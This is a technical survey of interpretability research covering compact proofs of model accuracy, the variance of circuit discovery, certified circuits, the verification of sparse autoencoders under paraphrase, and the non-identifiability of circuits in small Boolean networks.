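The model reads K whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. Most experiments use K = 4, which gives 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences. The transformer has one attention head, a 32-dimensional residual stream, no MLP and no normalization. It has 8,320 parameters, about as many as Somani's small model, but uses ordinary softmax attention. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these models from different random seeds, each on less than 2.5% of the sequences. On average, the models are right on 99.92% of all sequences.

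Each theorem states that a model's accuracy over all inputs is at least some number b. A program computes b from the model's weights, and a general argument, written by hand, shows that b never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights. A wrong explanation can therefore make b uselessly low but cannot make the theorem false. Nearly all of the proof is a record of the program's run, so Gross and colleagues measure proof length by the number of arithmetic operations. In an interview with Filan (2025), *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross stressed that length means the time needed to check a proof, not the time spent studying the network to find one.

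### Splitting the network into paths

With a single head, the logits at the last position are a simple sum:

logits = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + a₃c₃ + a₄c₄ + d.

Here aᵢ is the share of the last position's attention that goes to position i, and cᵢ is the vector of logits the head would output if it attended only to position i. The direct path, d, is the last token's contribution through the residual stream, bypassing the head. The attention scores and the cᵢ each split into a part that depends on the token and a part that depends on its position.

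The explanation is that the head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. A token's attention score rises by about 1.24 for each step up in size, so 50 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 49. When the head attends to a token above about 6, it raises that token's logit more than any other. In this explanation, the effects of position and the direct path are unimportant. Setting the positional part of the attention scores to zero does leave average accuracy almost unchanged.

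That experiment can't prove accuracy, because zero may happen to be a harmless value for the remainder. Gross and colleagues instead use pessimal ablation, which gives the remainder the value that does the most damage. If the head gives the right answer a lead of 8 over every other number, and the direct path can shift the difference between two logits by at most 5, the model must be right. If the lead is only 4, the program counts the sequence as a failure, even though the actual direct path may be harmless there.

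### Checking three tokens at a time

The first shortcut relies on a property of weighted averages. Take the sequence 50, 20, 31, 8, ignore the effects of position for now, and pick any wrong answer. Let v_t be the wrong answer's lead over 50 when the head reads only token t, and let w_t be the token's attention weight before softmax divides by the total. If d now stands for the direct path's contribution to the same lead, the wrong answer's overall lead is

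(w₅₀v₅₀ + w₂₀v₂₀ + w₃₁v₃₁ + w₈v₈) / (w₅₀ + w₂₀ + w₃₁ + w₈) + d.

Multiplying by the denominator, which is positive, doesn't change the sign and leaves a sum with a separate term for each token:

w₅₀(v₅₀ + d) + w₂₀(v₂₀ + d) + w₃₁(v₃₁ + d) + w₈(v₈ + d).

The sum for 50, 20, 31, 8 is halfway between the sums for 50, 20, 20, 8 and 50, 31, 31, 8. If the model is right on the last two sequences, their sums are negative, so the sum for the first is negative too and the model is also right on it. The program therefore needs to check only sequences made from the largest token, the last token and one other token. It accounts for position by assuming the least favourable arrangement. The number of token combinations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, however long the sequence is, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof.

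By the paper's estimate, brute force takes 2⁴⁷ operations and the cubic proof takes 2²⁵, about four million times fewer. The cubic proof guarantees 95.3% accuracy on average. A proof that uses no understanding of the model could run it on only some inputs and count the rest as wrong, so getting half of all inputs right would prove an accuracy of at least 50%. If each run takes as many operations as the brute-force estimate implies, 2²⁵ operations are enough to check only four sequences. That estimate seems high for such a small network, but even if each run took a hundredth as many operations, the proof could check only about 400 of the 16.8 million sequences.

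The cubic proof's advantage over brute force grows with K. For K = 20 there are about 10³⁶ sequences, and brute force would take 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 models with K = 5, 10 and 20, and the cubic proof gave average lower bounds on accuracy of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4% in under two minutes. Sampling put the true accuracy for K = 20 at about 99.5%, so it is the better way to find out how often the model is right, and the bound is mainly of interest as a test of the explanation.

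The cubic proof is a weak test of this kind. It uses the division into paths, but it doesn't assume that the head attends more to larger numbers, because the program computes the attention for every combination it checks. Someone who believed that the head attended more to smaller numbers could run the same program and get the same 95.3%.

### Shorter proofs, looser bounds

A proof that doesn't check every combination of three tokens has to use more of the explanation. The subcubic proofs group together all tokens that are smaller than the maximum by at least a certain gap, usually between 1 and 5, and assume that the head attends to the most harmful of them. This works only if the head gives little attention to small numbers. In the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, about 6.9% of sequences have another number too close to the maximum, and the program counts all of these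 as failures. Computing the gaps in the obvious way takes longer than the brute-force proof, but this computation is part of finding the proof, so it doesn't add to the proof's length.

Bounding parts of the model separately also weakens the guarantee. Suppose one part contributes y to the right answer's lead and another contributes −y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. The total is always 0, but adding the two separate minimums gives −10, because the first occurs at y = 0 and the second at y = 10. To reduce this loss, one part's average behaviour for each y can be moved into the other's calculation before taking minimums. The two contributions in this example then cancel. In the actual proofs, this change doubles the guarantee.

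| Proof | Estimated operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Subcubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Subcubic, without the averaging step | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Subcubic, with simplified attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Subcubic, with the cheapest bounds on attention and the direct path | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The simplified scores in the fifth row come from the explanation. The token-dependent attention scores form a 64 × 64 table, with a row for each possible last token and a column for each token the head might read. The table is nearly rank one, which means that each entry is close to the product of one number for its row and one for its column. The column number measures the token's size. The program can therefore use two short lists of these numbers and a bound on the error, without computing the table.

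The last two proofs do not save any operations on a model this small. They would do so only with larger vocabularies, and even then the savings would be limited, because Gross and colleagues found no way to bound the copying part of the head without a full matrix multiplication. They say they don't understand well enough how the weights carry out the copying.

### Whether a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound

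Gross and colleagues ran 102 proof strategies on each of the 151 models: brute force, the cubic proof, and 100 subcubic variants. The variants combined ten ways of bounding the error in the attention scores with five ways of handling the direct path, each with and without the averaging step.

The rank-one description of attention fits some models better than others, and proofs that rely on it gave tighter guarantees for models whose score table was closer to rank one. In the group with the clearest trend, this closeness accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds. Gross and colleagues conclude that more faithful understanding leads to tighter bounds. The result is not very surprising, because these proofs subtract a bound on whatever the rank-one table misses, so a model with less left over should get a better guarantee.

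The pattern reverses across different kinds of proof, where proofs that use more understanding have looser bounds. Gross and colleagues measure understanding by counting the numbers a proof must look up rather than explain. Brute force leaves 2³⁰, one for each possible output token on each sequence, while the cubic proof leaves about 2¹⁴ and the subcubic ones 2¹² or 2¹³. The bounds loosen because a short description of a trained network omits details, and the proof has to assume the worst about them. A bound is therefore informative about an explanation only when compared with the bounds of other proofs of similar length.

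### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle is that these details can be harmless in practice but take a lot of computation to bound. Suppose each stage of a network adds up 100 values of about 1, with weights of 0.1 or −0.1 in no particular pattern. Most of the terms cancel, so the result is typically about 1. A proof that doesn't check the signs must allow for all 100 terms having the same sign, which gives a bound of 10. After three stages, the typical value is still about 1, but the bound is 1,000.

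The attention scores in the Max-of-4 models have this problem. The score table is a product of four matrices, and a shorter proof is meant to avoid multiplying them out. In the closely examined model, Gross and colleagues removed the main pattern from each matrix and looked at the product of what was left. Two entries in the same row of this product never differ by more than 1.85. On the same scale, the score rises by about 7 for each step in token size, so the error is at most about a quarter of a step.

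Calculations that take less compute can't establish this. Multiplying the matrices and then bounding the differences using the product's largest singular value (the most it can stretch any vector) gives 10.7. Multiplying the largest singular values of the four separate matrices gives 43, about six steps, which would allow the head to attend more to 44 than to 50. A measure of each matrix's size that takes even less compute gives 2,732, almost 400 steps on a scale that has only 63. A bound designed for the purpose gives 5.7 with some matrix multiplication and 97 with none.

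The leftovers contain some structure. When Gross and colleagues replaced the entries in them with random ones from the same distribution, the largest difference was usually about 1.3, well below the actual 1.85. They suggest that training allowed larger errors for larger numbers because a large maximum tends to have more space below it.

In the interview with Filan, Gross described projects that fine-tune networks to suppress such noise. This would not be enough for values that are noise for one task but useful for another, so Gross suggested rearranging the network to make the cancellation follow a known pattern that takes little computation to verify. Like Somani's calibrated network, the resulting model would be altered to make the proof possible.

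### Rival explanations of the same networks

Compact proofs are more useful when researchers disagree about a mechanism. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied them to networks with one hidden layer that combine permutations. A permutation of five objects is one of 120 ways to reorder them. Each network receives two permutations, x and y, and has to output x⋆y, the single permutation with the same effect as applying both. There are 14,400 input pairs.

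Two earlier studies had explained such networks differently. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that the network turns each permutation into a matrix, multiplies the matrices and converts the product back into a permutation. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that each neuron responds nearly the same way to whole families of permutations and helps rule out a set of answers, such as all those moving the second object to the fourth place.

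Wu and colleagues found that both studies had described real properties of individual neurons but not how the neurons work together. Their explanation is easiest to picture with four objects. Each permutation then corresponds to a rotation or reflection of a tetrahedron that moves its corners onto one another. With five objects, the corresponding shape has five corners in four dimensions. Each neuron belongs to a pair of corners, and a full set of 25 neurons covers all the pairs. When their outputs are added up, the logit for a candidate answer z depends only on

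x⁻¹ ⋆ z ⋆ y⁻¹,

where x⁻¹ and y⁻¹ undo x and y. This expression is the permutation that changes nothing exactly when z is the right answer. Every input pair therefore produces the same 120 logits in a different order, with the same one always on the right answer. If an idealized network with this structure is right on one pair, it is right on all 14,400.

The trained networks only approximate this structure. The verifier builds the idealized network from the explanation and computes its margin, the right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong one. For each input pair, it also bounds how much the real network's logits can differ from the ideal ones. If the margin is larger than that bound, the real network must be right on the pair. The guaranteed accuracy is the proportion of pairs whose margin exceeds the bound.

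On 100 networks, the new explanation gave an average guarantee of 50.4%, with about half the networks close to 100% and the rest at 0%. The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, while running every pair took 2.20 seconds. Wu and colleagues examined the networks that failed and found that many departed from the explanation, for instance because neurons for some pairs of corners were missing. In the 55 networks without a known departure, the average guarantee was 91.7%. This figure somewhat overstates the explanation's success, because the failures had prompted the search for departures. Still, the failed proofs revealed gaps in an explanation that the researchers might otherwise have applied to every network.

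The verifier based on Stander and colleagues' explanation guaranteed only 0% accuracy for every network. All 100 networks have the property the explanation describes, so this result doesn't make the explanation false. But the property leaves many of the weights undetermined, and the proof has to cover their worst possible values. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary. Turning an informal explanation into a verifier requires choices, and better choices might have given a better bound. They therefore treat a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation, but do not treat a loose one as strong evidence against it.

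Wu and colleagues consider interventions better at refuting explanations than at confirming them. Stander and colleagues had supported their account by changing values inside the network. When Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network for which the account could not be correct, the results still seemed to support it.

### From accuracy to mechanism

An accuracy bound applies to the whole model, so the proof has to account for every part of it, including any backup routes that tests of an isolated circuit can miss. When a proof uses an idealized network, as in the permutation study, a high bound also shows that the explained mechanism is enough to produce the guaranteed accuracy, however the rest of the model behaves within its proven limits.

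*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) goes further and says that proving a bound better than the trivial one generally requires a causal explanation of the model's mechanism. That explanation can be incomplete, however. The cubic proof guarantees 95.3% accuracy without any claim about which numbers the head prefers. A high bound also doesn't rule out a different explanation that shortens the proof just as much.

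The bounds also describe average accuracy, which can hide failures on rare kinds of input. Gross responds that the proofs already divide the inputs into groups and bound each group separately. So the same method can give more weight to the inputs that matter most, though the resulting bound may be much worse.

### Beyond proofs written by hand

Each of these proofs required researchers to study one task and write a verifier for it. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended the approach to a modular-addition network's MLP, which the original analysis had left unexplained. It interprets the neurons as performing numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve by adding up thin strips. This interpretation lets researchers bound the MLP's error without checking every input.

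*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate such proofs automatically. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of many layers from a single set of features. The proof measures how far the reconstruction is from the real activations at the first layer and carries that error forward:

error at layer l ≤ K × (error at layer l − 1) + new error at layer l,

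where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 3 and each layer adds 0.1, the bound grows from 0.1 to 0.4, 1.3 and 4.0 over four layers. For complete language models, the bounds are still too loose to guarantee anything, although they are informative within a single MLP layer.

Part of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron, because the proof is meant to treat each feature separately. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature accounted on average for only 30% of a neuron's total feature input. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on the other features raised this share to 80% but also increased reconstruction error by about 20%. The proof could then use one feature per neuron with less error.

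To get around the problem, Gross and colleagues also suggest giving up worst-case guarantees and estimating how errors typically combine. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does this for wide networks with random weights, where cancellation is predictable. Trained networks remain an open problem because their weights contain structure that the estimate has to take into account. According to the paper, finding that structure will probably require access to the network's training history.

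## Whether an explanation survives new examples and paraphrased input

The tests and proofs so far mostly start from a circuit that someone has already found. Researchers usually find a circuit by searching over a set of example inputs, and other examples might have given a different circuit. Explanations based on sparse features have a similar problem, because rewording a sentence can change which features are active.

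### Rerunning the search on different examples

Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a discovered circuit as an estimate that varies with the examples used to find it. They study EAP-IG, a standard method that uses gradients to estimate how much each edge matters, averages these estimates over the examples, and keeps the edges with the highest averages. They run it repeatedly on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, changing the examples each time. The tasks are identifying an indirect object, predicting a later year, and choosing a verb that agrees with its subject.

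The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of them. Two 20-edge circuits that share 15 edges have 25 distinct edges in total, so their overlap is 15/25, or 0.6.

| How the examples changed | Mean overlap between circuits | Circuit disagrees with full model |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled from the same dataset, with repeats | 0.56 | 44% |
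| Newly generated | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased | 0.80 | 15% |

Paraphrasing changed the circuits, with an average overlap between 0.64 and 0.89 depending on the model and task. This change is fairly mild, since two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.80 share about 89% of their edges. Resampling the original examples (bootstrapping) changed the circuits much more. The difference is larger than it appears in the table, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the verb task, where bootstrap circuits were unusually stable. For the five combinations of model and task with both results, the average bootstrap overlap is only 0.43.

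That gap is hard to explain by sampling alone, because a bootstrap sample should vary about as much as a newly generated one. On the indirect-object task in the base Llama model, bootstrap circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, while circuits from newly generated data disagreed on only 15%, so the two experiments may have differed in more than the resampling. A circuit that disagrees with the model on two-thirds of prompts would also be a poor explanation even if every search found it.

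The circuit found also depends on the method's settings. When Méloux and colleagues varied several of them at once in GPT-2 small, 330 searches selected 464 different edges in total. The most common edge appeared in 92% of the circuits, but the fiftieth most common appeared in fewer than half. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report how much a circuit changes under bootstrap resampling.

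### Different wordings, different circuits

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace some of the variation to how EAP-IG scores edges. The method moves the input in small steps from an altered prompt to the normal one, then multiplies the total change in an edge's value by the average gradient along the way. Suppose the value rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps, while the gradient is 0, and stays at 1 in the second, while the gradient is 4. EAP-IG gives the edge a score of 1 × (0 + 4)/2 = 2, although the change in its value had no effect on the output. Their replacement, CEAP, multiplies the change in each step by the gradient in that step, giving 1 × 0 + 0 × 4 = 0. Circuits found from different samples generally overlapped at least as much with CEAP as with EAP-IG.

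Wording still affects which circuit is found, even with better scoring. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts written in several sentence templates. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between them, which suggests that the model itself uses different edges for different sentence forms.

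This result is compatible with the overlap of 0.80 under paraphrase because the two studies measured different things. Méloux and colleagues averaged the scores over a whole dataset before selecting edges. An average over many prompts can be stable even if it doesn't describe the computation on any single prompt well.

A circuit with a good faithfulness score may still combine several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that when a dataset mixes two tasks, standard methods return one circuit that combines both mechanisms and is about as faithful as the circuits found for each task separately. It proposes grouping examples with similar computations first, then finding a circuit for each group. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) finds such groups within the indirect-object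 task. It also reports that models reuse the same components across languages but often send language-specific signals through them, so two circuits with the same components may work differently.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable because there are unlimited possible templates. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, since unlimited templates could still fall into a few groups, as the verb prompts did. They also tested the weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues, hoping that sparsity would make a model use one circuit for all templates. Circuits for different templates did overlap more in sparser models, but so did circuits for different tasks. The increase may only mean that each component is used for more tasks.

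### Voting on each component

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, accept that individual searches vary and keep only the components on which nearly all of them agree. Their procedure works with any discovery method. It deletes each example with a fixed probability p, runs the method on the remaining examples, and repeats this, usually 1,000 times. Let q be the probability that a run includes a given component. With a threshold τ of at least 0.5, the rule is:

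- if q > τ, certify the component in;
- if 1 − q > τ, certify it out;
- otherwise, abstain.

The final circuit contains only the components certified for inclusion. Because q is unknown, Anani and colleagues use the votes to calculate a confidence bound on q, corrected for making thousands of decisions at once. For an image classifier with 3,840 candidate components and a threshold of 0.95, a component needs about 98% of the votes to be included, and the confidence that all the decisions are right is 99.9%.

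The certificate covers a number of edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. This number is the certified radius:

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With a threshold of 0.95 and a deletion probability of 0.9,

log 0.55 / log 0.9 = 5.67,

so the radius is 5 edits.

The formula follows from a short argument. Take two datasets that differ by r edits and apply the same random deletions to both. With probability pʳ, the deletions remove every edited example, so both runs receive the same data and return the same circuit. The results can therefore differ in at most a fraction 1 − pʳ of runs. A component that started with more than τ of the votes still has more than

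τ − (1 − pʳ),

which is at least one half as long as pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ. Solving for r gives the formula. In the example, five edits can change up to 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of the votes, so a component with 95% keeps at least 54%. Six edits could bring it down to 48%.

The theorem in *Certified Circuits* states that a certified decision stays the same after any r edits, but the proof shows only that the majority stays on the same side. If a component's share of the votes drops to 54%, it still has a majority, but the rule would abstain on it, so the certified circuit could change. With a deletion probability of 0.9, the proof doesn't rule out that a component with every vote could fall to 90% after a single edit, which is below the threshold of 0.95. The certificate also doesn't prevent edits from adding a component to the circuit when the rule had previously abstained on it.

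The certificate also doesn't cover rephrasing a whole dataset, because rewriting 100 prompts counts as 100 edits. Anani and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues' paraphrase results as motivation, but the bootstrap results are closer to the problem Anani and colleagues solve.

### Smaller and more accurate circuits

Anani and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers and on GPT-2 small. For the main image experiments, they used ResNet-101, a convolutional network, and ran the search on 50 photographs from each of 100 ImageNet categories. They used a deletion probability of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.95, which gives a radius of one edit. They then set everything outside each circuit to zero and measured how often the circuit recognized images of its own category. The table gives the best result over all circuit sizes, followed in brackets by the proportion of components kept.

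| Test images | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| Photographs chosen to fool classifiers (ImageNet-A) | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |
| Unusual settings and poses (OOD-CV) | 20% | 73% (40%) | 93% (27%) |
| Blurred photographs (ImageNet-C) | 57% | 72% (70%) | 92% (42%) |
| Objects outside ImageNet's categories (ImageNet-O) | 81% | 93% (70%) | 98% (42%) |

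The certified circuits were smaller and scored higher on every set. They also scored higher than circuits chosen by a simple majority of the same 1,000 runs, so dropping components with split votes seems to help. For digital watches, many of the dropped neurons responded to hands and wrists instead of the watch. A certified search took only 2.4 seconds, compared with about 1.0 for an ordinary one, because the program calculates each image's scores once and reuses them.

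The improvement was much smaller for ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies images, where the best accuracies differed by at most about two percentage points. In GPT-2 small, ordinary and certified circuits both got every answer right on three tasks with familiar prompts, but the certified circuits were smaller. They kept 13% of the edges instead of 30% on the indirect-object task, and 1% instead of 4% on a later-year task. On a harder version of the indirect-object task with distracting text added, certified circuits raised accuracy from 85% to 91%.

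The GPT-2 certificates have radii of 8 to 59 edits, which is large for datasets of 100 prompts. All radii of 42 or more rely on deleting each prompt with 99% probability. That leaves one prompt per run on average, and about 37% of runs would have none. To reach even the lowest threshold used, 85% of the votes, a component must also be selected in most of the empty runs. These certificates therefore depend partly on what the discovery method returns when it has no data.

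### Why a stable selection need not be causal

A discovery method that ignores its data and always returns the same ten neurons would pass this test, even if those neurons had nothing to do with the behaviour. Every vote would be unanimous, and raising the deletion probability would make the radius arbitrarily large. The certificate applies only to the stability of the selection procedure, so causal evidence has to come from the discovery method or from separate interventions.

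The discovery method made a large difference. When Anani and colleagues ranked neurons only by how active they were, the certified circuits reached 36% on ImageNet-A. Ranking them by a gradient-based estimate of their relevance to the output gave the 94% in the table.

A circuit can be highly accurate on new examples without explaining the model's behavior. The full ResNet-101 recognizes only 7% of the ImageNet-A photographs, so a circuit that recognizes 94% of them behaves differently from the model and can't explain why the model fails on them.

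The accuracy test also uses only images from the circuit's own category, so a circuit that called every image a crocodile would score 100% on crocodiles. The ImageNet-O result suggests that this is a real concern. None of those images belongs to any of the 1,000 categories, so a score of 98% means that the circuits nearly always gave their category's label to objects outside it. Running each circuit on images from other categories would show how much of its accuracy comes from a bias towards one answer.

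### Sparse features under paraphrase

Ladner and Althoff verify sparse autoencoders and transcoders layer by layer. They also measured how much the 20 most active features of these replacement networks can change when someone rewords a sentence.

One test of robustness to paraphrase used Wikipedia sentences, each containing a target word with many meanings. A minor paraphrase replaces one word before the target with a synonym, and a medium one replaces all the content words before it. For a major paraphrase, a language model rewrites the sentence. The researchers ran the model under study on the paraphrases and recorded the values in its residual stream at the target word. The smallest and largest values of each entry define a box, and they used a gradient-based search to look for the point in the box where the top 20 features overlap least with the original ones.

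The table shows the average overlap across layers, again as a Jaccard index. If 10 of the 20 features stay the same, the index is 10/30, or 0.33.

| Model | Replacement | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
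| Gemma 3 1B | autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

Ladner and Althoff conclude that even minor rewording changes the dominant features. But these overlaps come from the worst points found in the boxes, which may not correspond to any actual sentence. If one paraphrase gives two entries the values (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1), the box also contains (1, 1), which takes one value from each paraphrase. With hundreds of entries and only a few paraphrases, nearly all of the box consists of such mixtures.

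Their main example, the word "culture" in a request about culturing a sample with laboratory equipment, has the same limitation. Four of the eight strongest features in Gemma 2 2B originally had biological labels, and all four disappeared at the point the search found. The search started from substitutions such as "somebody" for "someone", but it could move anywhere in the resulting box, so the overlap for the reworded sentences themselves could be much higher.

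### Bounding the error of a replacement

Stable features are not enough, because a replacement network that kept the same 20 features active on every input would have a perfect overlap. Ladner and Althoff therefore also require the replacement to stay close to the original. Let H be the box of residual-stream values at one layer. An autoencoder is δ-equivalent to the model on H if

for every h in H, ‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ,

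where SAE(h) is the reconstruction and ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute value of any entry. For a transcoder TC, the condition is ‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖∞ ≤ δ. Despite the name, this is agreement within a tolerance, and it doesn't involve a reference program.

The verifier bounds the error by enclosing each ReLU between two lines, much as α,β-CROWN does for the image networks, except that here the lines are parallel. The whole autoencoder then becomes one linear map plus a range of possible error, which the verifier subtracts from the original values.

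With a single number, the calculation fits in a few lines. Let h range from −0.1 to 0.3, and let the autoencoder return ReLU(h). Over this range,

0.75h ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ 0.75h + 0.075,

so the error h − ReLU(h) lies between 0.25h − 0.075 and 0.25h. The lowest possible value is −0.1 and the highest is 0.075, which proves δ-equivalence for δ = 0.1. The true error reaches −0.1 at h = −0.1, so no smaller δ would work.

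For a real autoencoder, Ladner and Althoff try to prove that the error is at most δ. They halve δ if the proof succeeds and double it if it fails, until they have one value that succeeds and one that fails, then narrow the interval between them. The proof gives an upper limit on the true error, and a separate search for bad inputs gives a lower limit. These limits can be far apart, especially when the replacement keeps only a fixed number of features active. The Llama autoencoder keeps 32 of its 131,072 features active, and for major paraphrases at layer 1, the verifier could not determine for almost any feature whether it would be one of the 32. It still proved a median bound of 1.9, while the search found errors of about 0.19.

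### Training a replacement that is easier to verify

The error can be small on the original sentences but large elsewhere in the box. Ladner and Althoff retrained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder with a penalty on the size of the whole set of possible errors, which reduced the proven bound by 90%. The autoencoder also became sparser, averaging 14 active features instead of 74.

The bound is still very loose. Its median was about 50, while the paraphrases typically moved residual stream entries no more than about 0.7 from the centre of the box. For a quarter of the sentences, the bound was above 870. The training also made the autoencoder somewhat worse at reconstructing the original sentences. In a test with a radius of only 0.01, the median bound was 30 for the retrained autoencoder and 11 for the original.

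Retraining helped less with the features that people would read. A feature is guaranteed to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others could reach its lowest possible value. Only two or three of the original 20 passed this test. The others might also survive every real paraphrase, since the test covers the whole box and assumes the worst case for each feature separately.

Some of the instability may come from the language model rather than its replacement. GPT-2 changed its predicted next word on 21% of the minor paraphrases, and a faithful replacement should reflect a real change in the model's computation. Ladner and Althoff consider the model's fragility a reasonable explanation for the low number of guaranteed features. But the 21% doesn't show how much of the feature change is due to that fragility, because it measures changed predictions, while the overlaps come from the worst points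 in a box. Comparing features only on real paraphrases that leave the prediction unchanged would help separate the two causes, although the model might still reach the same prediction in a different way.

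## Tiny Boolean networks in which many explanations pass every test

Even if a search returned the same circuit every time, other circuits might pass the same tests. Nobody can rule this out for GPT-2 small, which has too many possible circuits to list, but researchers can check it in a network of a few neurons. In 2025 Méloux and colleagues, whose work on resampled data showed how much circuits vary, used such networks to ask whether mechanistic interpretability is identifiable. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine its value uniquely. They found that the field's own standards, applied to these networks without any sampling error, did not come close to singling out one explanation of a behaviour.

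### Four exhaustive searches

Méloux and colleagues trained small MLPs on logic gates such as XOR, which have two input bits and so only four possible inputs. The number of possible circuits is manageable only in tiny networks. An MLP with two hidden layers of two neurons each has 10 connections, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to keep some and delete the rest. With three neurons per hidden layer there are 262,144 ways, and with four about 268 million.

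Researchers usually explain a network either by finding a circuit and then working out what it computes, or by proposing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues listed every option at each step of both approaches instead of stopping at the first one that worked.

Starting from the network, they listed the circuits that give the right answer on every input. For each circuit, they then listed the interpretations, which are the consistent ways to read its neurons as logic gates. Reading a neuron this way means deciding which of its values count as true and which as false.

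They started from the task and listed candidate algorithms, which are formulas that compute the gate. For each formula, they listed the mappings from its intermediate values to groups of neurons. A mapping is perfect if interchange interventions always produce the answer the formula predicts, and minimal if it contains no unnecessary neurons.

One XOR network had 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 interpretations each. That makes more than 45,000 combinations of circuit and interpretation, all of which fit the network's behaviour perfectly. Starting instead from candidate algorithms and mapping them onto the network gave 159 perfect minimal mappings, even though only two algorithms were tried.

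### Two explanations of one network

An invented network with four hidden neurons shows how this can happen. It combines the two XOR networks used earlier to introduce interchange interventions:

p = ReLU(a + b)
q = ReLU(a + b − 1)
r = ReLU(a − b)
s = ReLU(b − a)
output = p − 2q + r + s

The output is 2 if exactly one of the inputs a and b is 1, and 0 otherwise. If any output above 0.5 counts as "true", the network computes XOR. Deleting r and s leaves a circuit that counts the ones in the input, and deleting p and q leaves a circuit that compares the two inputs.

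| | Counting explanation | Comparing explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons kept | p and q | r and s |
| What they detect | p: at least one input is 1; q: both are 1 | r: only a is 1; s: only b is 1 |
| Final step | true if p is active and q is not | true if either is active |
| Answers on 00, 01, 10, 11 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |

Both circuits are perfect, and they share no hidden neurons. The explanations also give incompatible accounts of the network's intermediate steps. In the counting explanation, the answer depends on whether both inputs are 1, but no neuron in the comparing circuit represents that. We can't use minimality to choose between them, because both have two neurons and neither works with only one.

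The example also shows that totals like 85 and 536 may count close variants of the same explanation separately. Of the 16 possible sets of hidden neurons, six compute XOR correctly, but four of those six just add neurons to one of the two small circuits. The counting circuit has eight consistent readings if a cut-off separates each neuron's true values from its false ones. Either side of each cut-off can count as "true", which gives four readings. For example, p can mean "at least one input is 1" or "neither input is 1". The number then doubles because the final gate can treat the impossible case "neither input is 1, but both are" in either of two ways. The eight readings are therefore close variants of one another.

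Some mappings may also be near-duplicates. If one layer passes a value unchanged to the next, an algorithm's intermediate value can be correctly matched to a neuron in either layer. The number of explanations that pass is therefore larger than the number of different accounts of the mechanism. Still, two incompatible explanations that pass are enough to show that the tests do not determine a unique one.

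### How the number of explanations changes

In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, the number of passing explanations grew rapidly with network size but fell when a single network learned several gates at once, presumably because fewer neurons could duplicate each other's function. They also searched part of a larger network that classifies handwritten digits and found 3,209 circuits that reproduce its behaviour, so the problem also occurs outside networks trained on logic gates.

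*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* varied the design and training of small Boolean networks to see when equivalent circuits appear. Networks with wider hidden layers had significantly more of them. Simpler tasks tended to leave a network with one causal pathway but more redundant circuits, which fits the result for networks that learn several gates. Methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly associated with uniqueness. This gives some reason to doubt that weight-sparse training will produce unique circuits as well as small ones, though the networks here were far smaller than the language models of Gao and colleagues.

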